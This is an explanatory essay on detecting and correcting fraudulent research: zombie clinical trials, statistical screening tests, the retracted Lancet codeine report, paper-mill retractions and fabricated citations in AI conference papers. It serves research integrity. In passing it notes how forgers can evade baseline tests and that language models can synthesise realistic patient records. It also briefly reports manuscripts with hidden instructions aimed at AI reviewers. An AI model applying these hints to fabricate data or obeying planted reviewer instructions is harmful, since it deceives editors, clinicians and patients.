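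They also considered whether LaCour had uploaded the wrong file by accident, perhaps practice data for a class. But they could reproduce one of the paper's main results exactly from the file, so it was evidently the one behind the paper. They said that no single irregularity was conclusive. LaCour's confession was only partial. According to Green, he admitted that he had falsely described at least some of the data collection. Green asked Science for a retraction on 19 May, four days after the phone call to the survey firm, and the journal retracted the paper about five months after publishing it.

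A year later, Broockman and Kalla published a real experiment in Science, which found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation could substantially reduce prejudice against transgender people. So a reviewer who judged LaCour's main claim plausible would have been roughly right about canvassing, but would still have let a fabricated study through.

### What Toner-Rodgers could have posted

"The hero here is open data," Broockman told Retraction Watch. Toner-Rodgers could say that he had promised a company not to publish its records, and many honest economists are bound by similar promises. But he could have posted part of the data without revealing much. His main results needed only each team's monthly counts of materials, patent filings and prototypes. For 221 teams over 50 months, that would have been 11,050 rows, with no chemical formulas, names or products. A company might still object,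 but a supervisor could have asked to see the file privately.

A checker couldn't directly apply Broockman and colleagues' tests, because there is no public survey of materials laboratories for a forger to copy. A checker could still look for irregularities caused by real events, such as a two-month gap in a team's output after its furnace broke, or a rush of patent filings before a deadline. Inventing such details consistently takes a lot of work, and a forger who doesn't know the industry won't know which ones to invent.

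A forger who has read about LaCour can add the cluster of answers at 50 that was missing from his data, but the survey firm would still say it had never heard of the project.

Since the scandal, MIT's economists have discussed examining the raw data behind graduate students' papers, and Acemoglu expects people in economics to "become more paranoid". But people who question research can still face a backlash, as Stuart Buck did after he too questioned Toner-Rodgers's paper. Kalla recognised the reaction from ten years earlier, when he and Broockman had worried about what their colleagues would think of them for exposing LaCour.

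## What a journal found when it asked for raw data: clinical trials submitted to Anaesthesia

Anaesthesia, a British medical journal, has already asked authors for the raw data from their clinical trials, a step that MIT's economists discussed. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal and a hospital anaesthetist in Devon, assessed 526 randomised trials submitted to it between 2017 and March 2020.

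For 153 of the trials Carlisle had individual patient data, meaning a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. For the other 373 he had only the manuscript and its summary tables, which is what peer reviewers normally get. He published the results in 2021:

| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without it | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
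| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Carlisle was about 30 times as likely to call a trial a zombie when he had its spreadsheet. Some of that difference may come from how he chose which authors to ask for data, but it still suggests that even an experienced investigator misses most of a trial's problems when he has only the manuscript.

### What "false" and "zombie" meant

Carlisle used "false data" broadly. His examples in *Can we trust the data?* (2024), the text of a lecture, range from copied patients to a miscalculated body mass index. He called a trial a zombie when its false data were so bad that "the results of the trial were compromised" and he no longer found it credible. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) re-examined the last year of Carlisle's trials and defined a zombie more practically, as a trial that would have deserved retraction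 if the problems had come to light after publication.

Neither definition requires fabrication. If a research assistant sorts one column of a spreadsheet and forgets to sort the others, the pain scores end up beside the wrong patients. The results are then worthless and the trial could well count as a zombie, even though the patients are real and nobody lied.

Later papers have often missed this. Mol, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*, write that 26% of the trials were entirely fabricated. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, write that 26% contained fabricated data. Ioannidis (2024), in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, puts the share of zombies at 30% to 40%. All three papers are about making research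 more reliable. (Carlisle rounds up too, telling his audience that 30 trials in every 100 are "literally incredible".)

### What a spreadsheet can reveal

Here is an invented extract from the spreadsheet of a painkiller trial. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 on the day after surgery.

| Patient | Group | Age | Height (cm) | Weight (kg) | BMI | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Drug | 47 | 171 | 82 | 28.0 | 3 |
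| 12 | Placebo | 63 | 158 | 59 | 23.6 | 6 |
| 13 | Drug | 35 | 180 | 77 | 23.8 | 2 |
| 14 | Placebo | 52 | 165 | 70 | 25.7 | 11 |
| 51 | Placebo | 47 | 171 | 82 | 28.0 | 5 |
| 52 | Drug | 63 | 158 | 59 | 23.6 | 4 |
| 53 | Placebo | 35 | 180 | 77 | 23.8 | 6 |
| 54 | Drug | 66 | 174 | 88 | 24.1 | 3 |

Patient 14 has a pain score of 11 on a scale that stops at 10, and patient 54's BMI is given incorrectly and should be 29.1. Either could be a typing slip. But patients 51 to 53 have the same ages, heights and weights as patients 11 to 13, in the same order, while their groups are swapped and their pain scores are different.

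Coincidence is a poor explanation for the copied block. Suppose that two unrelated patients have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching on age, height and weight. A trial of 100 patients contains 4,950 pairs, so a single match would be unremarkable. But the chance that three patients in a row would match another three in a row is about one in 200 million. Accidentally pasting the rows twice doesn't explain the block either, because the pain scores would then match as well.

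A reader of the published paper would see none of this. For these eight patients, the paper would give a mean pain score of 3.0 on the drug and 7.0 on placebo, so the drug would seem to work.

Carlisle also found copied fragments of rows and columns, and spreadsheets with too many or too few of certain numerals. Some authors could not send a spreadsheet because a fire had damaged the hard drive, border officials had confiscated it, or an earthquake had crushed it.

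In *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2024) began with a list of 102 checks for spotting untrustworthy studies, and 33 of the checks involve inspecting individual patients' records. They mention a trial of ivermectin for Covid-19 whose spreadsheet contained repeating blocks. Several reviews that pooled ivermectin trials had concluded that the drug reduced deaths, but the clear benefit disappeared once researchers excluded the suspect trials.

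Bramley and colleagues looked for features that might identify a zombie without its spreadsheet, and found little of use. All 35 zombies from that year came from single centres, but so did 168 of the other 174 trials. The zombies had fewer authors (a median of five against seven) and were submitted sooner after recruitment ended (149 days against 309). Nearly all the trials in both groups were registered. Eight of the 35 zombies came with an offer to share the data on request, about twice the rate among the other trials, so such an offer is not a reason to trust the data.

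### Comparing the groups before treatment

Carlisle was already known for a test that needs only a published table. In the 2000s he reviewed 737 trials of drugs for nausea after surgery, 68 of them by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. The side effects in Fujii's trials were oddly uniform. In one example, 3 patients had a headache in each of three groups of 40. Peter Kranke, a German professor, had pointed out the pattern in a letter published in 2000, but the letter led to no investigation. When Carlisle asked the editor of Anaesthesia to look into Fujii's work in 2010, the editor suggested that Carlisle do it himself.

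Carlisle's test uses the table that compares the groups at baseline, before treatment. If patients were assigned to groups at random, any baseline difference in average age or weight is due to chance. Each variable has a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Across many honest trials these p-values should be spread evenly, with a tenth of them between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. If someone invents groups that are too alike, the p-values cluster near 1.

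Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, explain how to get one figure for a whole trial. They subtract each p-value from 1 and convert the result to a z-score, which is its position on the normal curve in standard deviations from the middle. They then combine the z-scores of all k variables:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

Suppose a trial reports four variables with p-values of 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. None of these is strange by itself. The z-scores are −1.17, −1.28, −1.41 and −1.64, so Z is −5.50/2 = −2.75. Chance would produce groups this similar only about three times in 1,000.

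This calculation assumes that the variables are unrelated, which they often aren't. If two groups have the same average weight, their average waist measurements will probably match too. If each pair of the four variables had a correlation of 0.8, the divisor would be √(4 + 12 × 0.8) ≈ 3.7 instead of 2. Z would then be about −1.5, and chance would produce a value that low or lower about 7% of the time.

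In Fujii's case, Carlisle could combine results from many trials by one author. He compared the odds of the pattern in them arising by chance to the odds of picking one particular atom from all the human bodies on earth. An investigation followed, and Fujii now has 172 retracted papers.

Most editors have one trial by someone they've never heard of, and here the test is much weaker. Klang and Olsson applied it to 568 trials that PubMed, an index of medical papers, had added over 18 days in February 2022. They called a trial extreme if its combined value fell in the top or bottom 5%, so about 10% of sound trials should be extreme by chance. They found 149, or 26.2%. (The resemblance to Carlisle's 26% is a coincidence.)

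Chance would account for about 57 of the 149. Mislabelled tables could explain 32, since researchers often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error. In a group of 100 patients the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a table that labels the standard error as the standard deviation can make ordinary differences look ten times too big. When Klang and Olsson assumed correlations of 0.8 between all of a trial's variables, the share of extreme trials fell to 9.2%, slightly below what chance predicts. They doubt that all the variables are so strongly correlated, but nobody knows the actual correlations.

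Most of the extreme trials also had groups that were too different (104) rather than too similar (45). With an assumed correlation of 0.4, there was no surplus of trials with too-similar groups. Groups that differ too much suggest botched randomisation or misprinted tables more than invented data, although a clumsy forger could also produce them. Klang and Olsson recommend the test for choosing which trials to examine more closely, and warn that it can't show whether a particular trial is bad or why.

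A forger who knows about the test can easily pass it by drawing both groups' ages at random from the same bell curve, which produces the sort of differences that honest randomisation would.

### How solid is the 26%?

Carlisle didn't ask a random sample of authors for their data. At first he asked only occasionally, presumably when something bothered him. From March 2019 the journal routinely asked for the data from trials from the countries that submitted the most, and from any trial it had provisionally accepted.

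The figures for the final year are therefore more useful, because suspicion played less part in the requests for data. Bramley and colleagues report that 138 of that year's 209 trials had patient data, and 35 of those (25%) were zombies. Carlisle found none among the 71 trials without data, though there would have been about 18 if zombies were equally common in both groups. Either zombies were much rarer in those 71 trials, or he missed some because he had no patient data to check. Even if he missed none, 17% of the year's trials were zombies, which is alarming.

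All of this assumes that Carlisle's judgements were correct. He made them alone, and he knew which trials had come with data. Bramley and colleagues reused his classifications without access to the spreadsheets and describe the categories as subjective. Other people might well have disagreed with him. When Mol and colleagues had several people apply an early version of their checklist to the same papers, the answers matched only 65% of the time. A spreadsheet also gives a suspicious editor thousands more numbers to find fault with, which may increase false alarms as well as the detection rate.

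Nobody can measure either rate, because nobody has established independently which of the trials were sound. Wilkinson and colleagues note that no gold-standard test for inauthentic studies exists. But one can work out how much false alarms would matter. Suppose that Carlisle caught 90% of the real zombies and wrongly condemned a share f of the other trials. If s is the true share of zombies, then

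0.26 = 0.9s + f(1 − s)

s is 29% if there are no false alarms, 20% if f is 10%, and about 9% if f is 20%. A false-alarm rate of 20% seems too high if the usual evidence was copied patient data, but an outsider can't rule it out without the spreadsheets.

Ioannidis and his colleagues had a more reassuring experience when they asked for the data behind trials in the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, two journals that required authors to share their data. Almost half of the authors did, and the reanalyses gave results very similar to the published ones. But authors with something to hide could choose not to reply, and a fabricated dataset can reproduce the published results, as Michael LaCour's did.

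Those trials had also been published in good journals, whereas Carlisle was looking at submissions, and Anaesthesia accepted only 18 of the 209 it received in the final year. He thinks at least a quarter of the papers submitted to any journal are too compromised to believe, but one journal in one specialty is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

### What happened when the journal asked everyone

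Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, describes a later and simpler exercise. From June 2023 to February 2024, Anaesthesia emailed researchers whose trials it was sending to peer reviewers and asked for the patient data and the code used to analyse them. Bramley could analyse 68 of these requests. Researchers sent data in 59 cases (87%) and complete code in 24 (35%). Most of the manuscripts did not say whether data were available.

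Journals can get the data if they ask while authors are still hoping to be published. But one group of authors refused on ethical grounds, and another wouldn't send any data until the journal accepted its paper. A third withdrew its paper after the journal emailed to ask for data, for reasons that are unclear.

Six groups (9%) replied that they had found errors in their own manuscripts before anyone at the journal had looked at their data. Requesting data is a very easy way to catch honest mistakes. Bramley did not investigate whether the data were genuine or even whether they reproduced the results, so the 87% measures only cooperation, and the 59 groups that cooperated could easily include a forger.

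### How many trials a journal would have to audit

Ioannidis describes a mathematical model of science with careful, careless and fraudulent researchers. If all three get the same rewards and none are penalized, the careless and fraudulent eventually become the majority because they can produce papers with less work.

A journal could change this without analysing every spreadsheet. Suppose that a fabricated trial is worth G to its author, that the journal audits a share a of trials at random, that an audit catches a share d of the fabricated ones, and that getting caught costs the author P. Fabrication does not pay if

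a × d × P > G

With illustrative values of 1 for the gain, 10 for the penalty and 50% for the detection rate, the journal has to audit more than 20% of trials. During Bramley's nine months, 78 trials got past the editors' first look at Anaesthesia, so the journal would need to audit about 16 of them, or fewer than two a month.

If the auditor has only the manuscript, though, the detection rate might be 5%. The journal would then have to audit 200% of its trials, which is impossible. Random audits therefore won't deter anyone unless the journal has the spreadsheets or the penalty is enormous.

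In practice the penalty is often tiny. When a journal rejects a zombie before publication, there is nothing to retract, so other editors and readers don't hear about it. Authors had resubmitted 23 of the 35 zombies that Bramley and colleagues studied, either to Anaesthesia or elsewhere, and 17 of those showed no sign of changes. If rejection delays authors by only a few months and the paper can still come out elsewhere, P might be 0.5, and even a perfect audit of every trial at one journal would not deter them.

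An author faces a serious penalty only if the journal reports them to an employer who is willing to investigate. This can take a long time, and Fujii's case made no progress for a decade after Kranke's letter. Heavier penalties also do more harm to honest authors when the auditor makes a mistake. With the same illustrative numbers and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest author faces an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.1, or a tenth of what the paper is worth. Editors should therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, and consider punishment only after the investigation.

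### When software can write the rows

Carlisle collected his spreadsheets before language models that could fabricate trial data were widely available. A forger who has to invent 100 patients by hand will be tempted to copy some rows. A language model can write a short program that draws ages, weights and outcomes from suitable distributions, with sensible correlations and no two patients alike.

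Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three language models summary statistics on 12 variables from real patients with hip fractures, and had each model produce 1,000 patient records. One model's records differed from those statistics by an average of only 0.027 standard deviations. The method was meant to help researchers who lack access to real records, but a forger could apply it to the summary table of any published trial. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, found that some datasets made with customised versions of GPT passed forensic analysis as authentic, although others had suspicious distributions.

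Tests of published summary figures won't help much either. One of them, GRIM, checks whether a reported mean is arithmetically possible. If the ages of 20 patients are recorded in whole years, their mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so 47.32 is impossible. This catches people who make up the table but, as Mo and colleagues point out, not someone who generates the rows first and then calculates the means correctly. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect tables written by AI, also notes that the older tests weren't designed for papers written entirely by a language model.

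As a result, an editor who repeated Carlisle's audit now and found fewer zombie trials couldn't tell whether researchers had become more honest or forgers had stopped copying rows.

Editors could ask for more than the spreadsheet. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) discusses the same problem in physics, where a paper typically shows 5 to 10 datasets chosen from hundreds or thousands. It suggests that examining all the primary material would probably be enough to show that the data are real. For a clinical trial, that would mean consent forms, pharmacy orders, scanned charts and the logs of the monitoring machines. A forger would have to make all of these agree, which is much more work than inventing one table. But the author would still supply them, and software will presumably get better at forging them too.

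A better check would bypass the author, as calling Surgisphere's hospitals would have done. An editor could pick 20 patients at random from the spreadsheet and ask the hospital's records office to confirm that people of those ages had those operations on those dates. If the author had invented a fifth of the patients, the chance that all 20 were real would be about 1% (0.8²⁰). Privacy law would complicate this, and in a small hospital the records office might answer to the author. All 35 zombie trials were also single-centre, so the editor would have had no second hospital to ask.

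Carlisle expects that editors and readers will remain unable to tell real data from false, and thinks the institutions that produce research should be responsible for solving the problem. He suggests a tamper-resistant ledger that tracks each measurement from collection to final analysis, with read-only access for outsiders. The ledger would make real readings much harder to alter, but it would be less effective against a researcher who attaches the monitor to a colleague and enters the reading under an invented patient's name.

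## How a false paper is retracted or corrected: the Lancet case report on codeine and breastfeeding

Anaesthesia could reject the trials that Carlisle disbelieved because it had not published them yet. After publication, someone has to persuade the journal to tell its readers that a paper is false. The Lancet retracted the Surgisphere paper within two weeks, but took 20 years to retract a short report about a baby in Toronto.

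The baby died in 2005, aged 13 days, with a very high level of morphine in his blood. His mother had been taking Tylenol No. 3, a painkiller that combines acetaminophen (paracetamol) with codeine, which the body partly converts to morphine. Gideon Koren, a celebrated pharmacologist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), recounts in MDedge's *Morphine Poisoning via Breast Milk* that the coroner contacted him. Koren and his co-authors published their explanation of the death in The Lancet in August 2006 as *Pharmacogenetics of morphine poisoning in a breastfed neonate of a codeine-prescribed mother*.

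An enzyme called CYP2D6 turns codeine into morphine. The mother had a duplicated gene for this enzyme, which made her an "ultra-rapid metabolizer". Koren and his colleagues concluded that her body had made unusually large amounts of morphine and that her milk had given her son a fatal dose.

According to Zipursky and Juurlink (2020), in *The Implausibility of Neonatal Opioid Toxicity from Breastfeeding*, regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada then warned nursing mothers about codeine largely because of this one baby. The British regulator advised nursing mothers against it in June 2013, and the Breastfeeding Network, a British charity, also traces concern about the drug mainly to the 2006 report. Singapore's regulator, the HSA, copied one of the report's mistakes in *Codeine toxicity in breastfed infants*, which gives the mother's later dose as 30 mg twice a day, although she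 had taken it every six hours.

### The measurements that readers did not get

Zipursky and Juurlink, two pharmacologists in Toronto, argue that the mother's milk could not have contained enough of the drug. She had frozen some of it three days before the death, and it contained 87 nanograms of morphine per millilitre. Suppose the baby drank a litre a day, about twice what a baby of his size would normally drink. He would have taken in

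87 ng/mL × 1,000 mL = 87,000 ng = 87 micrograms

of morphine. The suggested dose by mouth for a baby of 4 kg goes up to 3,200 micrograms a day, or about 37 times as much.

The mother's genes don't account for the Toronto baby's blood morphine level of 70 ng/mL. Ultra-rapid metabolizers who take codeine get about 45% more morphine into their blood over time than people with the usual genes. In other breastfed babies whose mothers took codeine, blood morphine reached at most 2.2 ng/mL, and a 45% increase would raise that to about 3.2 ng/mL.

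Morphine could still have built up over several days if his kidneys had failed. A computer simulation of that worst case reached 54 ng/mL. Because of the mistake in the report, the simulation used too low a dose, and with the right dose it might have come close to 70. Zipursky and Juurlink doubt that his kidneys had failed, since his paediatrician had noted five wet nappies the day before he died.

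The codeine is much harder to explain. The table combines their figures with one finding reported in Global News' *Lancet retracts study linking infant's death to codeine in breast milk*.

| Measurement after death | Result | What one would expect from milk alone | In the 2006 report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine in blood | 70 ng/mL | At most about 2 ng/mL | Yes |
| Codeine in blood | 300 ng/mL | At most about 6 ng/mL | No |
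| Acetaminophen in blood | 5.9 mg/L | Much less, since milk gives a baby at most 5% of the mother's dose for its weight | No |
| Codeine in stomach contents | Present | Perhaps a trace | No |

A mother who converts codeine unusually fast should pass on more morphine, not more codeine. But the baby's codeine level was about seven times the typical peak in ultra-rapid metabolizers who had swallowed a 30 mg dose. Zipursky and Juurlink took this figure from the original toxicology report rather than from Koren. They conclude that the baby's own body converted codeine into the morphine that killed him. The codeine in his stomach is weaker evidence, because milk contains a little codeine and the laboratory seems to have recorded only that it was present, not how much there was.

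A sceptical reader in 2006 could have raised another objection without any of these figures. Millions of nursing mothers have taken opioids over two decades, and Zipursky and Juurlink found no other confirmed death. Suppose that a million of those mothers took codeine and that 3% were ultra-rapid metabolizers, which makes 30,000 babies. If none of them died, the risk to each is probably below 3 in 30,000, or one in 10,000. (Doctors may have missed some deaths, so the true limit is looser than that.)

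None of this establishes how codeine reached the baby. Juurlink has said that the levels fit only with someone giving the baby the medicine directly, and that he doesn't know who did or why. The mother angrily rejects this and points out that he has no evidence of it. Ontario's coroner is investigating and has not determined the manner of death. Two of Koren's original co-authors, J. Steven Leeder and Andrea Gaedigk, published a 14-page challenge to Juurlink in November 2026, arguing that he underestimates how unusual newborn physiology is. They may have a point about newborns, but readers of the 2006 report could not have debated it without the codeine figure.

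### A twelve-page draft cut to one page

Koren's first draft was twelve pages long and included both the codeine and the acetaminophen levels, according to The New Yorker's *Did a Celebrated Researcher Obscure a Baby’s Poisoning?*. The mother had kept a copy and sent it to the magazine. Koren had not hidden the figures from The Lancet, which asked him to cut the paper to a page. The figures disappeared during the cuts.

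Nobody has established why he removed them. He had a motive, because they didn't fit his explanation, but he had already shown them to the people he would have needed to deceive. Lack of space is a poor excuse, because "blood codeine 300 ng/mL" is only four words. The journal told Global News that authors are responsible for the completeness of what they publish, even when an editor asks them to shorten it. That is reasonable, but it also means that an editor at The Lancet had received, before publication, the most important number in the case, which critics had to find for themselves.

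### Complaints from 2008 to 2026

In a 2008 letter to The Lancet, Edinburgh toxicologist Nicholas Bateman and his colleagues questioned whether breast milk could deliver a fatal dose. Koren's group replied that the mother was a rapid metabolizer. The journal printed the exchange and left the report unchanged, so anyone who looked it up would have seen two groups of experts disagreeing.

Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026) reports that Juurlink asked The Lancet to retract the report in 2020. Two Canadian journals that had published columns about the same baby also received retraction requests. They sent the columns to two outside experts. Both experts judged the findings unreliable, and the journals retracted the columns that year. One expert also worried that readers could identify the family.

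The Lancet referred the matter to SickKids, and the hospital decided that it was a "scientific disagreement". Juurlink says the hospital asked Koren and three of his co-authors whether they stood by their findings, which he doesn't consider a competent investigation.

The next complaint came from Parvaz Madadi. She became Koren's graduate student shortly before the report came out and later co-authored several papers with him on the subject, according to the introduction to her guest post, *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report about codeine* (2026). Her name was on both retracted Canadian columns, although she says she wrote neither. On 20 January 2026, a few days before The New Yorker published its investigation, she wrote to The Lancet alleging that Koren had falsified the toxicology data. The journal issued an expression of concern on 3 February and asked SickKids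 to look again.

This time the hospital found that leaving out the codeine and acetaminophen results amounted to falsification. The Lancet retracted the report ten months after Madadi's letter, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet retracts report by former SickKids pediatrician on infant’s death* (2026).

SickKids says its two inquiries reached different conclusions because they examined different allegations, the first about scientific rigour and the second about missing data. This explanation is only partly convincing, since Zipursky and Juurlink had mentioned the unreported codeine in the abstract of their 2020 paper. The case suggests that the wording of a complaint can matter as much as the evidence behind it. An institution may treat a complaint that a paper's conclusion is implausible as a scientific disagreement, but investigate when a critic uses the same numbers to allege falsification.

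### A supporting case that never happened

Doctors who doubted the Lancet report could find what looked like a second case. In 2010 Koren and Michael Rieder published "Baby boy blue" in Paediatrics & Child Health, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society. The paper described a baby poisoned by opioids in breast milk and gave a detailed account of how this had happened.

Juurlink had spent about ten years looking for credible cases when he shared a taxi with Rieder and asked about this one. Rieder told him, "Oh, we made it up", according to Western Standard's *Canadian scientific journal failed to indicate 138 of its reports were fictional*. Rieder later said they had written it as a cautionary tale for teaching. The article didn't disclose that the case was made up, and at least one court case cited it.

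In February 2026 the journal added a notice to 138 case reports saying they were fictional. Other papers had cited these reports 218 times. The headline of the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *'Deeply troubling': Pediatric journal's fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies* gives a much larger number, presumably because it also counts papers that relied on those papers. Juurlink wants the journal to retract "Baby boy blue" outright, and a correction seems inadequate because the patient is fictional.

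So Koren was an author of the Lancet report, both Canadian columns and the invented case. A doctor who found all four might have counted them as four pieces of evidence, although three were about the same baby and the other was fictional.

### What editors are supposed to do

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose members include many journals and publishers, publishes retraction guidelines and flowcharts for handling suspected misconduct. It advises its members but cannot retract papers itself.

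Anyone can raise a concern, even anonymously. The editor should judge the evidence, not the person who sent it. Normally the editor asks the authors for an explanation and, if the concern is about data, for the underlying records. The editor may also consult an independent expert. If the authors don't reply or their answer is unsatisfactory, the editor asks their employer to investigate. A retraction doesn't require every author's agreement, and the notice should state who is retracting the paper and why.

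Contacting the authors first is fair, since many apparent problems have innocent explanations. But it also warns a forger and gives them time to fabricate evidence, which took Stephen Glass only one night.

The editor then has three main options:

| Notice | When COPE's guidelines call for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small part of the paper is wrong but the main findings stand | The mother's misreported dose, if nothing else had been wrong |
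| Expression of concern | The evidence is inconclusive, an investigation will take a long time, or the employer won't investigate properly | The Lancet's notice of February 2026 |
| Retraction | There is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of error or misconduct. Plagiarism, unethical research and manipulated peer review are also grounds | The Canadian columns in 2020 and the Lancet report in 2026 |

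An editor can therefore retract a paper without proving that anyone lied. The Canadian journals acted because the findings were unreliable, and needed only two experts who understood the pharmacology. FitzGerald recommends separating validity from fraud in this way. The Lancet waited for a finding about the authors' conduct, which took six years longer and left the more useful question of validity open. As Global News points out, its retraction does not cover whether the science was sound or whether nursing mothers should avoid codeine.

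The Lancet could also have published an expression of concern in 2020, when it first sent the matter to SickKids. This would have taken very little effort and would have warned doctors for the next six years.

### Why corrections take so long

A journal can't force an author to hand over data. Anaesthesia could at least ask while its authors still wanted to be published, but once a paper is out, the author has nothing to gain by cooperating and can stop answering emails. By 2026 reporters could not reach Koren, who had left SickKids in 2015 and moved to Israel. According to HeadTopics' *The Lancet Retracts 2006 Study Linking Breast Milk Codeine to Infant Death*, a summary of CBC reporting, nobody could fully investigate the complaints about authorship and ethics because he was unlikely to take part.

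An employer has more power to investigate, since it can search its own files and question its own staff. But it also has a reputation to protect and usually investigates in private. SickKids cited confidentiality in declining to give details of its findings about the Lancet report, so outsiders can't check whether its first inquiry was as thin as Juurlink claims or what changed in the second.

The hospital already had good reason to be suspicious of Koren. He had founded its Motherisk laboratory, whose drug and alcohol tests courts used in child protection cases until an investigation found them "inadequate and unreliable". The hospital then scrutinized more than 400 of his papers, and a former interim chief executive said its staff screened manuscripts to decide which retractions to request. It did not request the retraction of the most influential one, the Lancet case report. According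 to Retraction Watch, Koren had six retractions by February 2026.

Authors can also sue. In 2015 Mario Saad, a Brazilian diabetes researcher, sued the American Diabetes Association to stop its journal from retracting his papers. A federal judge declined to block the journal, which later retracted them. Even a publisher that wins such a case can spend much more time and money than it would have spent ignoring the complaint. I suspect this burden is heaviest for small journals with part-time editors.

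### How often journals act

Clear evidence doesn't guarantee a quick correction either. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney, and her colleagues found 712 papers on human genes that misidentified the short DNA or RNA sequences used in their experiments. An author might report switching off one gene with a sequence that targets another gene, or none. Anyone can check this against a public database in a few minutes, without asking the author for anything. Three researchers who study fake papers, two of whom had worked on that search, wrote in The Conversation in 2025 that 97% of the 712 remained uncorrected.

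Ben Mol, whose checklist for suspicious trials came up earlier, has spent years with his colleagues reporting trials in women's health to the journals that published them. They have raised concerns about hundreds of papers, and many of the complaints have waited years for a decision. These cases are harder to settle than the gene sequence cases because the editor usually needs patient data. But missing data can't be the whole explanation for the delays, because journals were also slow to act on errors that anyone could look up and have left fabricated references uncorrected.

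### Citations and advice that outlive a retraction

Researchers keep citing papers after journals retract them. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited an already retracted paper. Only 722 (5.4%) showed any sign that the author knew of the retraction. Some of the other citations may have been harmless, such as a passing mention in a list, but readers would have had no warning from any of them.

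Even a well-publicized retraction often goes unmentioned when the paper is cited. Science magazine checked 200 papers that cited the Surgisphere studies, whose retractions had made headlines around the world, and more than half didn't mention the retractions. A PDF downloaded before a retraction carries no notice of it, and authors often copy references from their own earlier papers without reopening the cited studies.

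Medical advice has been even slower to change. *Codeine and Metabolite Concentrations in the Breastfed Neonate*, a paper from May 2026, notes that doctors still deny codeine to breastfeeding women. Health Canada told Global News that it was reviewing the latest science, and Canada's Drug Agency expects to release a systematic review in autumn 2027, 21 years after the original report.

The retraction doesn't show that codeine is safe for nursing mothers. Health Canada says its 2008 assessment also used other case reports, and Leeder and Gaedigk still think doctors should keep codeine as a second choice. However, the warnings have also had drawbacks. Zipursky and Juurlink write that doctors increasingly prescribe stronger opioids such as oxycodone instead of codeine, which may put mothers at greater risk of addiction. Juurlink also fears that investigators have blamed breast milk for infant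 deaths that had other causes.

### Hindawi and the reviewers who were part of the problem

Publishers can retract papers quickly when they don't investigate each one in depth. Nature reported that journals retracted a record 10,000-plus papers in 2023, over 8,000 of them from Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley had bought two years earlier.

Many of the papers had appeared in special issues, which outside researchers edit as guests. Paper mills, companies that produce manuscripts and sell the authorship, had exploited these issues by getting cooperative people in as editors and reviewers. A reviewer might therefore have been working for the deceiver, whereas in the earlier cases honest reviewers lacked the evidence to spot a deception.

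Suppose a special issue receives 40 manuscripts, 30 of them from a paper mill. If honest reviewers accept all 10 genuine papers and reject 80% of the mill's, 6 of the 16 accepted papers, or 38%, come from the mill. If the mill controls the reviewing, all 40 are accepted and its share is 75%. Honest reviewers might well be much better at catching mill papers than a careful forger's work, since many mill papers are nonsense.

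Hindawi's standard notice shows how a publisher can act on this scale. *Retracted* (2023) withdraws a paper about premature babies whose families received follow-up care through the messaging app WeChat. In it, Hindawi lists six signs of manipulation, including incoherent content, inappropriate citations and rigged peer review, and says the investigation found "one or more" of them. Readers can't tell which ones applied to this paper or whether the babies existed. Hindawi also says it did not investigate whether the authors knew about the manipulation.

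This is a sensible way to deal with thousands of papers, because readers mainly need to know which ones not to rely on. SickKids and The Lancet took most of a year to reach a finding about one page. Peer review can also be manipulated in newer ways. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to a report that manuscripts with hidden instructions for AI reviewers have been published.

Mass retraction is harder on honest authors. Someone who sent a genuine study to one of these special issues could receive the same notice as a paper mill's customers. They could hardly prove their reviewers were genuine, because journals don't usually tell authors who reviewed their work.

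## References that do not exist: language-model citations in reviewed papers

Reviewers can check a manuscript's references without the author's help, because anyone with a search engine can find out whether a cited publication exists. Yet dozens of papers with made-up references passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference on artificial intelligence.

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for spotting AI-written text and dubious citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the company found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, though GPTZero's own page gives 51 papers in one place. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. GPTZero profits from this kind of publicity, but its staff checked every listed reference by hand, and it published the list so sceptics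 can look them up.

Some of the references had obviously fake authors, such as "John Smith and Jane Doe" and "Firstname Lastname and Others". Ansari classified 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. In four, the main problem was a genuine arXiv identifier that belonged to a different paper. A reviewer who clicked on such a link would find a real paper and could easily miss that it was the wrong one.

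### How a language model makes up a reference

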